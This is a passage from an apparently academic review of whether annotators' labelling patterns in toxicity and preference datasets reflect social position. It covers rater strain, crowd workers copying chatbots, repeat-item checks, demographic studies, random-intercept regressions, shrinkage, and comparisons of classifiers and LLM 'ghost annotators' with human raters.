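Annotators may also judge differently when they are under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work for long periods under distressing conditions may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people in this state, and that it raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$. If the probability would otherwise be $p_0$, the overall probability is

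$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, a probability of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

Shared conditions can also make colleagues label alike. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. In position mining, a cluster of similar fingerprints might therefore reflect one contractor's workload rather than a view that its members hold outside work.

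These numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no measurements of annotators. It proposes a hypothesis, five predictions and a way to test some of them. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators' states changed in this way. Their planned pilot would look for comforting language in the answers of three versions of one language model. This can test their measures but not the effect of strain on annotators. A researcher with dated labels and annotator codes could look for two of the warning signs they list: labels that drift during a work session, and many annotators changing at once, for example after an update to the instructions.

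### The fingerprint of a language model

Some annotators secretly use a language model to do the work, and their labelling patterns are then those of the model. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated a summarisation task on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

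Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed workers using language models. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Workers also use AI in commercial projects. Cox reports that contractors who were training OpenAI's models lost their jobs for it.

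Most of this evidence concerns writing, and Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure whether their estimate applies to other tasks. Choosing a label takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators have less reason to cheat, but a label also contains no prose that could reveal cheating. The most common warning signs among the 44 researchers surveyed were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and only speed is useful for checking labels.

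*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that works without any text. The developer obtains labels from a language model and measures how well annotators' answers match after accounting for those labels. Suppose the model labels 100 comments harmless, but ten are veiled insults. Two people who read the comments will tend to mark the same ten as toxic. If they copy the model instead, they will agree on all 100, but their agreement will contain no information beyond the model's labels. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets.

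Copying is a particular danger for position mining because annotators who use the same chatbot would have almost identical fingerprints and could form the tightest cluster in the dataset. A researcher might then mistake the chatbot's judgements for the most widely shared human view. This problem can affect newer datasets, though the Wikipedia toxicity labels are old enough to avoid it.

### Four recognisable annotators

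There is good evidence that some annotators have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* describes an experiment on VariErr, the sentence pairs that four people labelled with written explanations. The researchers turned each label and its explanation into an embedding, $e$, and the sentence pair into another, $x$, both scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of $e$ that points in the same direction as $x$:

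$$e' = e - (e \cdot x)\,x$$

When the subject matter has less influence, a classifier has to rely more on how each person responds. The classifier trained on 250 sentence pairs and then had to identify the annotator on another 250. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from the average of fifty annotations by the same person.

Averaging helps because the subject changes from one item to the next, while a person's habits recur. If the differences between items were independent, averaging fifty annotations would shrink them by a factor of √50, or about seven. In a second dataset, where four people judged whether two questions were paraphrases, the classifier was right every time with just ten annotations.

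There are reasons to be cautious about the 96.4% figure. The researchers drew 160 groups of fifty from only about 230 test annotations per person, so the groups overlapped heavily. The test used new items but no annotations from a later date. It also involved only four people, who are much easier to tell apart than four thousand would be.

The researchers also ran a permutation test to check whether the annotators' explanations differed more than chance would produce. They measured 20 features of the writing, such as its length and how often it used words like "might". For each feature they calculated

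$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between annotators' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

They then shuffled the annotators' codes within each sentence pair to break the link between one person's responses to different items. In the real data, $\eta^2$ averaged 0.0385, compared with a mean of 0.0065 over 5,000 shuffles. None of the shuffles produced an average as high as the real one, so the p-value was 1 in 5,001, or about 0.0002. The Wikipedia ratings could be shuffled within each comment in the same way.

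The annotators therefore had consistent habits, but this test measured how they wrote, not which labels they chose. Much of the classifier's accuracy also came from the explanations. Using only the 20 writing features, it correctly identified the annotator from a single annotation 50.2% of the time. The four annotators also used the labels in different proportions, but a choice between three labels reveals far less than a written sentence. A fingerprint is based only on labels, so these results don't show that annotators would be as easy to recognise from it, which also matters for their privacy.

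### Checks for a fingerprint

The within-item shuffle works for labels too. In the example from the first section, Dev and Eli were the only two of five annotators who called the four swearing comments toxic. Five people can form ten different pairs. If one shuffles the labels within each comment, the probability that the same two people get the "toxic" labels all four times is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1000}$$

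Chance is therefore a poor explanation for their agreement. But the calculation would be the same if both had misread the instructions or used the same chatbot.

Repeated items show whether a person gives the same label twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15–20 items per person, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. If someone really gives the same label 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about nine percentage points. This is accurate enough to spot random clicking but not to rank careful annotators. The repeats should include disputed items, because almost everyone will label an easy item, such as a thank-you note, the same way twice.

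A researcher can also split each person's items in half, build a fingerprint from each half, and see whether the two resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. The fingerprints should use proportions and not raw sums, so that an unusual mix of topics cannot create the match. Random halves show whether a pattern is reliable across items. If the correlation between them is $r$, the standard estimate of the full fingerprint's reliability is

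$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

so a correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 0.75. Comparing the earlier half with the later one can also reveal fatigue or a change in working conditions.

The table gives the results one would expect for different kinds of annotator, assuming that most of the others work carefully.

| Reason for an unusual fingerprint | Repeated items | Early and late halves | Within-item shuffle |
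|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Labels often change | Similar | Pattern stronger than chance |
| Choosing one label for everything | Same labels | Similar | Pattern stronger than chance |
| Growing fatigue | Labels may change | Different | Pattern may be stronger than chance |
| No opinion about the items | Labels often change | Similar only if the person has a habit, such as choosing the middle label | Pattern only if the person has such a habit |
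| A different reading of the instructions | Same labels | Similar | Pattern stronger than chance |
| Copying a chatbot | Mostly the same labels | Similar | Pattern stronger than chance |
| A different view | Same labels | Similar | Pattern stronger than chance |

An annotator with a different view can get the same results as one who misread the instructions, copied a chatbot or chose one label throughout. The developer needs other quality controls to tell them apart. Control items catch people who click at random or always choose one label. A chatbot will usually get such items right, so to find copied labels, the developer has to compare the annotator's labels with the chatbot's. To find out whether annotators read the instructions differently, the developer can ask them to explain some of their labels, preferably in a live conversation, because a chatbot can write explanations too.

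## Do labelling patterns reveal social position?

An annotator can pass every check in the previous section and still have a labelling pattern unrelated to their social position. Studies of how the two are related use questionnaires about gender, age, race, education and politics, and most compare labels between known groups. Someone reading a fingerprint has to infer the group from the labels instead.

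### Groups that label differently

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 social media posts. (*Personas with Attitudes*, cited earlier for this experiment, reports 12 posts.) Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words that did not refer to anyone's identity. The participants then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes. The table shows how some of these answers correlated with participants' average ratings.

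| Annotator's answers | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| More conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| More traditional values | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |
| Stronger belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant | not significant |

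Politics accounts for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, and racist beliefs for 33% (these are the squared correlations). Conservatives judged anti-Black posts less harshly than liberals did, but swearing more harshly. A fingerprint with separate rows for the two kinds of post would keep this difference visible.

Race mattered less than attitudes. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, averaging 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell-shaped curves, a randomly chosen Black participant would have a higher average than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to rate African American English more harshly, but found no significant difference.

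In a second study with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. For anti-Black posts, however, the only significant or nearly significant associations were with attitudes, not with politics, race or gender.

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments from 262 people, a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Compared with Asian annotators of the same gender, age and education, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale, White annotators 0.10 points lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. People aged 60–64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

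Some effects appear only when traits combine, which social scientists call intersectionality. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) studied the data now known as DICES, in which 252 people in the US and India judged the safety of chatbot replies in 1,340 conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. But South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower than white men's. Averaging over all women would partly hide both differences.

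In one of the conversations, a user announced a search for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 white raters. The history of lynching may have influenced their judgements. Homan and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often such gaps occur.

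The combined effects are also less certain than they appear. The study had only 24 Asian raters who were not South Asian, so the estimate for East Asian women probably depends on about a dozen people. The largest differences were between the three phases of data collection, which used mostly different raters. The known factors, including phase, explained 28.1% of the variation, and adding the combined effects of race and the other factors raised this to 29.7%.

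Labels can depend on what annotators know as well as on their identity. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, run in the Netherlands and repeated in the US, in which people labelled the positions that parties took in short political statements. When a sentence expressed no explicit position, people who knew more about politics were more likely to infer one. The disagreements also differed between the two countries. A questionnaire about age, gender and race would not have revealed why these annotators disagreed.

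*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) examined polarisation, where the ratings of a comment form separate peaks. If men's ratings form one peak and women's another, the polarisation disappears within each gender. Gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation in four datasets, and groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators, differed more. But in the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarised however the researchers grouped the annotators.

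The small number of annotators per comment may explain part of that. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, gives the ratings 1, 1 and 3 a polarisation of 0.5 only because nobody chose 2. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results need about 20 annotators per comment, far more than most datasets have.

### Studies that found little

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared how men and women labelled four things: the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of texts, and whether a writer is committed to a claim. The researchers shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Only sentiment showed a significant difference (p = 0.021), with men choosing "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. On all four tasks,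 the researchers found no significant difference between how much people agreed with their own gender and how much they agreed with the other.

Even the sentiment result is weak, because Biester and colleagues chose which labels to compare after looking at charts of how men and women differed. The lack of a difference in the headline task is not very informative either, because the task had only three men and three women. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the strongest possible result, with the division by gender producing the largest difference, would happen by chance one time in ten.

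These tasks have little to do with anyone's identity, so the results don't contradict those of Sap and colleagues, who chose posts about race. Sexism relates more directly to many annotators' identities, but their labels still depend more on the text than on who reads it. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variation in whether an annotator called a tweet sexist.

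Using a small group effect to infer how an individual labels can easily lead to the ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950. White annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but many of them may not do so.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict their individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model has a shared part that processes the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version adds a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25–34. A third has the same extra layers but assigns people to groups at random, to check whether the extra layers alone improve predictions.

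The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. For women's labels, the F1 scores were 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order. Age, education and sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

This result suggests that someone who has an annotator's fingerprint would gain little from also knowing the annotator's gender, at least for predicting the next label. It doesn't show that the groups label alike, because the basic model had already learned from each person's own labels, which may contain any information that group membership would add. The 2023 experiment also used one trait at a time, so it could have missed effects from combinations of traits.

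In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested combinations of traits, including on annotators absent from the training data. They pooled 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators for five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each label from the text alone, from the text with the annotator's race, age, gender and education, or from the text with the annotator's ID code. For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, the four traits improved predictions a little and the ID code improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID code made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither the traits nor the ID code worked noticeably better than the text alone.

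The traits seem to have helped because they identified individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40–44 with a college degree, that description is enough to identify her. The researchers therefore compared people who had a unique combination of traits with people who shared a common one. The large gains were for the unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the common ones, so the model had learned the habits of individuals rather than groups.

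A real group difference could still have little effect on F1 scores. A shift of two tenths of a point on a five-point scale would rarely change which single label is most likely, so a model could account for the shift and still make almost the same predictions. The evidence is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotator codes made them worse.

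### Why each annotator needs a baseline

Studies disagree partly because they calculate uncertainty differently. Suppose two people from a northern town and two from a southern town each rate 100 comments on a five-point scale.

| Annotator | Town | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | North | 2.0 |
| Gus | North | 3.0 |
| Hana | South | 2.4 |
| Ivo | South | 3.4 |

The southern average is 2.9 and the northern average is 2.5. If each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of this 0.4 difference is 0.11 in a test that treats all 400 ratings as independent. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times, so the towns seem to have different standards.

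But the study has only four people. There are three ways to divide them into pairs, and the differences between the pairs' averages are 0, 0.4 and 1.0. Dividing them by town gives 0.4, the middle value, so there is no reason to think the towns matter. With one average per person, the standard error of the difference between the towns is 0.71. Having everyone rate another 1,000 comments would hardly reduce it, because it depends mainly on how much people differ.

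A regression can take this into account by giving each annotator a random intercept, or personal baseline:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta g_i + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s rating of comment $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $g_i$ is 1 if annotator $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the group difference. $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the baselines of the annotator and the comment, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. Without $a_i$, the model wrongly treats 100 ratings from one strict person as 100 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group.

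Pei and Jurgens included a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated that analysis with and without annotator baselines. The table gives three of the differences, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Difference in offensiveness rating | Comment baselines only | Comment and annotator baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with Asian annotators | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
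| Hispanic compared with Asian annotators | −0.41 ± 0.08 | −0.40 ± 0.28 |
| Non-binary people compared with men | −0.23 ± 0.06 | −0.23 ± 0.21 |

The estimates hardly changed, but the standard errors grew about 3.5 times and every significant group difference lost its significance. The size of the increase makes sense. If each person gives $m$ ratings and a share $\rho$ of the variation lies between people, ignoring the baselines makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

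$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Pei and Jurgens's annotators each rated about 50 comments. A factor of 3.5 then implies a $\rho$ of 0.23, so roughly a quarter of the variation that the comments didn't explain came from differences between annotators.

The original data can't settle whether race matters. In the reanalysis, the 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. If the estimate stayed at 0.19, the study would need about 730 annotators instead of 262 for it to be statistically significant.

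*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, may have the same problem. Its strongest demographic association was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used about 3,000 labelling assignments, but the paper mentions only 34 workers. Sap and colleagues avoided the problem by using one average per person for each kind of post in their first study and a random intercept for each person in their second. Homan and colleagues also included baselines for both raters and conversations.

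### What survives a stricter analysis

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues examined four datasets of harmful language. They looked at annotators' traits and attitudes, features of the text such as the number of hateful words, and interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. With hundreds of possible effects per dataset, some would look important by chance, so they used shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero unless the data support them strongly.

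A simple form of shrinkage multiplies each estimate $\hat\beta$ by a factor that depends on its standard error $s$:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{shrunk}} = \hat\beta \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of effect that the researcher expects beforehand. If $\tau$ is 0.05 (an invented value), an estimate of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.16 shrinks to 0.02. With a standard error of 0.02, it would shrink only to 0.16. Maurer and colleagues used a more elaborate version, the horseshoe prior, which leaves large and certain effects almost untouched. It still pushes small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, including real ones. They counted an effect as surviving only if its 90% interval excluded zero, and they describe their approach as quite conservative.

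They analysed two of the datasets in full, Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (after filtering). No annotator trait survived as a main effect (an effect on ratings in general) in either dataset. Features of the text made up most of what survived, five out of seven in the first dataset and 11 out of 15 in the second.

The other surviving effects were interactions. In the offensiveness data, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal, a pattern that looking at age alone would miss. At least one surviving interaction was an accident of sampling, because texts with many misspellings and slang words happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not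 hateful.

An interaction between an annotator's trait and a feature of the text is easier to detect than a main effect of the trait. Comparing a person's ratings of comments with and without hateful words shows how they react to those words and cancels out their personal baseline. A fingerprint could also show this kind of difference if its topics separated hateful words from other content.

However, people of the same age may also differ in how strongly they react to hateful words. To account for this, a model should include a separate reaction for each annotator, called a random slope, as well as a separate baseline. Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because the computation was infeasible. Their result for age and hateful words could therefore look more certain than it is, for the same reason that Pei and Jurgens's group differences did.

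For the third dataset, D3CODE, they randomly split the annotators into two halves that had similar backgrounds and had rated the same texts. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. One of these was a main effect, but of a moral attitude, the importance people attach to protecting others from harm. An interaction between being from Egypt and the number of abusive words survived in only one half. Someone with only that half of the annotators might have reported it as a cultural difference.

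The researchers analysed three subsets of the fourth dataset, which Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021. The only main effects that held in all three were whether an annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predict a toxicity rating well because they are nearly the same judgement as the rating, so we learn little from them about where that judgement came from.

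(The evidence on both sides overlaps more than the number of papers suggests. Maurer and colleagues, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, and the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues all used Kumar's data, and the 2025 study reused the ratings of Pei and Jurgens and part of DICES.)

### From labels back to a group

Even a well-established group difference may say almost nothing about one person. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 annotators, 200 belong to group A and 800 to group B. In group A, 40% label swearing strictly, and in group B 30% do. With this many people, the difference would be statistically significant. Now suppose an annotator labels swearing strictly. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this person belongs to group A:

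$$P(A \mid \text{strict}) = \frac{P(\text{strict} \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{strict} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{strict} \mid B)\,P(B)} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.25$$

The probability that the annotator belongs to A is 20% before we see any labels and 25% after we see the strict labels. There are 80 strict annotators in A and 240 in B, so anyone who concluded that a strict annotator belongs to A would be wrong three times out of four.

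The difference between Black and white participants in Sap and colleagues' first study gives a similar result. Black participants made up 13.3% of the two groups combined. If each group's ratings follow a bell curve, someone whose offensiveness rating of the anti-Black posts was one standard deviation above the white average would have a 16.5% probability of being Black.

A fingerprint contains many numbers, so weak clues can add up. In the invented example, a strict label for swearing multiplies the odds of belonging to A by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. Ten independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds by about 18, and an annotator who showed all ten would have an 82% probability of belonging to A. But the clues in a fingerprint are rarely independent. A generally strict person will be strict about several topics, so the second and third topics add little information beyond the first.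 More labels from the same person make it clearer how strict they are, but don't make strictness more typical of group A.

A researcher could test whether the clues together reveal a trait by training a program to guess it from some annotators' fingerprints, then comparing its accuracy on other annotators with that of always guessing the largest group. The low silhouette scores of demographic groups in the Wikipedia data suggest that the guesses would be poor, but do not rule out modest success.

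Two published results appear to show that labels reveal social position, but neither uses labels alone. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model whose learned annotator embeddings group people by political ideology 2.6 times as strongly as chance in one dataset and 2.3 times in another. However, the model received the annotators' demographic traits as input, so the embeddings would contain some of that information regardless of the labels. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports predicting race and gender substantially better than chance, but from answers to other survey questions.

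### More than a survey category

A defender of fingerprinting could reply that these studies measured social position badly. Categories such as "woman" or "aged 35–39" capture little of a person's life. Social position also includes class, migration, work, religion and experiences such as harassment, and these combine in ways that no list of categories covers. On this view, researchers have reason to look at the labels themselves, as Cambo and Gergle do, because demographic traits failed to predict them.

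The reply is partly right, since attitudes predicted labels better than race or gender did in Sap and colleagues' study, and some effects in the other studies appeared only in combinations. But attitudes are not the same as social position, and some are very close to the labels they predict. The racist-beliefs scale includes statements denying racial inequality, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism. Someone who agrees with the statements is unlikely to find the post racist. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the ratings may have influenced their answers.

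The reply also makes the claim hard to test. Labelling differences between demographic groups would support the link with social position, but a lack of differences would be taken to mean that the survey missed the relevant part of people's position. Any stable pattern would then count as evidence of position, and "social position" would mean little more than "the way this person labels".

A labelling pattern is not evidence of social position if a researcher would have accepted the opposite pattern as evidence too. For example, someone who often sees abuse online might become more sensitive to it or get used to it. Homan and colleagues cite Kumar's study of 17,280 people, in which those who frequently saw others become targets of toxic comments were less likely to call posts toxic. The opposite result would have seemed just as plausible.

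A claim about social position has to specify in advance which part of a person's life matters, for which items, and in which direction. For example, a researcher might predict that people who have received threats online will be stricter than others about insults aimed at the reader, but no stricter about swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. The researcher would ask about threats before the labelling starts, or let people describe their background in their own words and have someone who hasn't seen the labels code the answers. The analysis would estimate each annotator's baseline strictness and reaction to insults separately, and the researcher would repeat the study with new annotators.

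The prediction would fail if people who had received threats were equally strict about both kinds of comment, or if randomly assigned groups differed just as much. An imprecise null result from 262 people would be weak evidence against it, because a study that small can easily miss a real difference. A narrow interval around zero from several thousand people would be good evidence that receiving threats does not shape how people label insults.

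## Does a model take on the position found in its labels?

A classifier can have a fingerprint too. A researcher can treat its predictions as labels, build the matrix as for a person, and then compare the classifier with the annotators and place it on the same map. The classifier should label comments it did not see in training, because otherwise it may repeat memorised labels.

### Where the Wikipedia classifiers landed

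Cambo and Gergle trained logistic regressions on the toxicity labels. A logistic regression gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a comment and turns the total into a probability. Some of the models learned only from Cluster 0's labels, some only from Cluster 1's, and some from everyone's. Cluster 0 was the larger of the two groups that position mining had found.

They also varied the regularisation, which discourages large weights so that the model doesn't fit every accident in the training data. In its usual form, training looks for the weights $w_j$ that minimise

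$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C \sum_d \text{loss}_d$$

where $\text{loss}_d$ measures how badly the model predicts the label of comment $d$. A small $C$ keeps the weights small, and a large $C$ lets the model follow the training labels more closely.

Most models trained on one cluster's labels ended up close to that cluster. Models trained on all the labels were closer to one cluster or the other depending on $C$. A developer could therefore shift a model's apparent position by adjusting $C$, without changing any labels.

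The models that best predicted each comment's most common label had strong regularisation, and they were positioned where there were very few annotators. Cambo and Gergle suggest that merging the labels had created a perspective that matches nobody's. Their scoring method, root-mean-square error, could contribute to this because it penalises one large miss more than several small ones. Suppose a comment's wording leaves a 60% chance that its most common label is −2 and a 40% chance that it is +1. Predicting −2 gives an expected squared error of 0.4 × 3² = 3.6. Predicting −1 gives 0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 2² = 2.2, so −1 scores better even though it is neither of the two possible labels.

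Few people are average in every respect, so a lack of annotators near the average position is not evidence of two camps either. If each annotator had a one in three chance of being close to average on any given topic, independently of the other topics, only about one in 1.6 million would be close on all 13.

Cambo and Gergle's warning about such maps applies to the models too, because the compression to two dimensions involves chance and there is no reliable way to validate it. One could instead use the original 65 numbers to calculate each model's average similarity to the members of each cluster.

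### Classifiers trained only on women's labels

A model trained on one group's labels may not agree best with that group. Binns and colleagues found an early example in the Wikipedia toxicity data in 2017. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random from the women who had rated it, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same for men and for a mix of both. They then trained ten logistic regressions on each kind of average and tested them on new comments. The table shows the share of toxic comments the classifiers caught.

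| Training labels | Toxic according to women | Toxic according to men |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 43% | 47% |
| Men's | 42% | 46% |

Even the classifiers trained on women's labels agreed more with men. (The paper describes this as more false positives on women's labels, but the figures show more missed comments, and the classifiers recognised harmless comments about equally well for both.)

Cambo and Gergle attribute the result to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning algorithm. If men react to particular words while women pay more attention to what a comment implies, a model that only counts words will reproduce men's labels more easily, whoever trained it. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

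Noise is a simpler explanation. The average comment was rated by 5.57 men but only 2.97 women, and drawing ten ratings from three women still gives only three opinions. If women's ratings of a comment vary as much as men's, chance adds about one and a half times as much variance to the women's averages as to the men's.

Because toxic comments are so rare, noisy test labels make any classifier look worse at catching them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier catches 47 of them without any false alarms. If noise swaps the labels of ten toxic and ten harmless comments in the test set, the classifier will catch only about 42 of the 100 comments now labelled toxic, but it will still clear more than 99% of the others. Binns and colleagues found this pattern. Noise in the test labels also fits their finding that the training labels changed the results by only one percentage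 point, while the test labels changed them by four. Having equal numbers of different men and women label each comment would show whether any of the gap remains.

### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared annotators with language models that had not been trained on their labels. They prompted four small open models, two Qwen and two Llama, to rate comments. For each comment, they recorded the probability each model assigned to every permitted label.

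They then calculated a non-conformity score for each human label, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit it:

$$\text{NCS}(t, y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\left[\left(1 - p(y \mid t)\right)^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} p(y' \mid t)^2\right]$$

Here $t$ is the text, $y$ is the annotator's label, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of permitted labels. With five labels, the score is 0.04 if the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 60% and each of the others 10%. If it gives every label 20%, the score is 0.16. If it puts 90% on one wrong label and splits the rest evenly among the other four, the score is 0.35, so a confident disagreement raises the score more than an uncertain one.

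A ghost prediction is a label that the model chose but no human gave to that item. Ghost predictions become much rarer as the number of annotators grows, because a large group leaves few labels unused. The last column below shows how often a model would make ghost predictions if it picked labels at random.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Permitted labels that someone used | Ghost predictions from random guessing |
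|---|---|---|---|
| 627 tweets, rated for hate speech | 5.5 | 58% | 42% |
| 2,094 YouTube comments, rated for unacceptability | 5.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 4,554 comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments, rated for offensiveness | 32.3 | 92% | 8% |
| 39,461 tweets, rated for violence | 5.9 | 35% | 65% |

Lai and colleagues compare a model with people by reducing each annotator's scores to their quartiles, the three values that divide the scores into four equal-sized groups. They build a similar profile for the model, called the "ghost annotator", using only its ghost predictions, and compare the profiles by cosine similarity.

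Cosine similarity is a poor choice for such short profiles. Two annotators with quartiles of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 have a similarity of exactly 1, although the model fits the second annotator's labels five times worse. The proportions between quartiles also can't differ much, because quartiles are in ascending order. If none of them is negative, no two profiles can have a similarity below about 0.58.

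### How far away is the furthest group?

Only the offensiveness dataset had a balanced range of annotators, so Lai and colleagues used it to compare ten groups defined by age, gender and region. For each group, they calculated the share of its members in the quarter of annotators nearest to the ghost. A group that was neither near nor far would have a share of about 25%. When the ghost came from any of the other three datasets, men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share for all four models. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias against this group's perspective, probably from their pretraining data.

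The difference is small. The men's share was between 21.3% and 21.8%, or about 36 of the 169 men, compared with an expected 42. With 169 people, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the group is about one standard error below 25%. Sorting annotators into ten groups at random would typically put the lowest group about one and a half standard errors below 25%.

The agreement between models adds little evidence, because every comparison uses the same annotators. The researchers also seem to have pooled the annotators' profiles. All twelve published shares for these men are multiples of 1/676, and 676 is four times 169, as if each man had been counted once per model. If so, similar ghosts would produce nearly the same ranking of groups for every model.

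When the ghost came from the offensiveness dataset itself, the men had the lowest share for only two of the four models. Their share was 13.0% for the smaller Llama model, which is hard to dismiss as chance, and 27.2% for the larger one, slightly above average.

It is also unclear whether being far from the ghost means disagreeing with the model. The ghost summarises cases where the model's label differed from every human's, so the model should fit badly the labels of annotators with a similar profile. By that logic, the model would agree more with the men who are far from the ghost. The paper suggests at one point that the ghost identifies the moderators whom the model least resembles, but it interprets the results as if distance from the ghost meant disagreement with the model.

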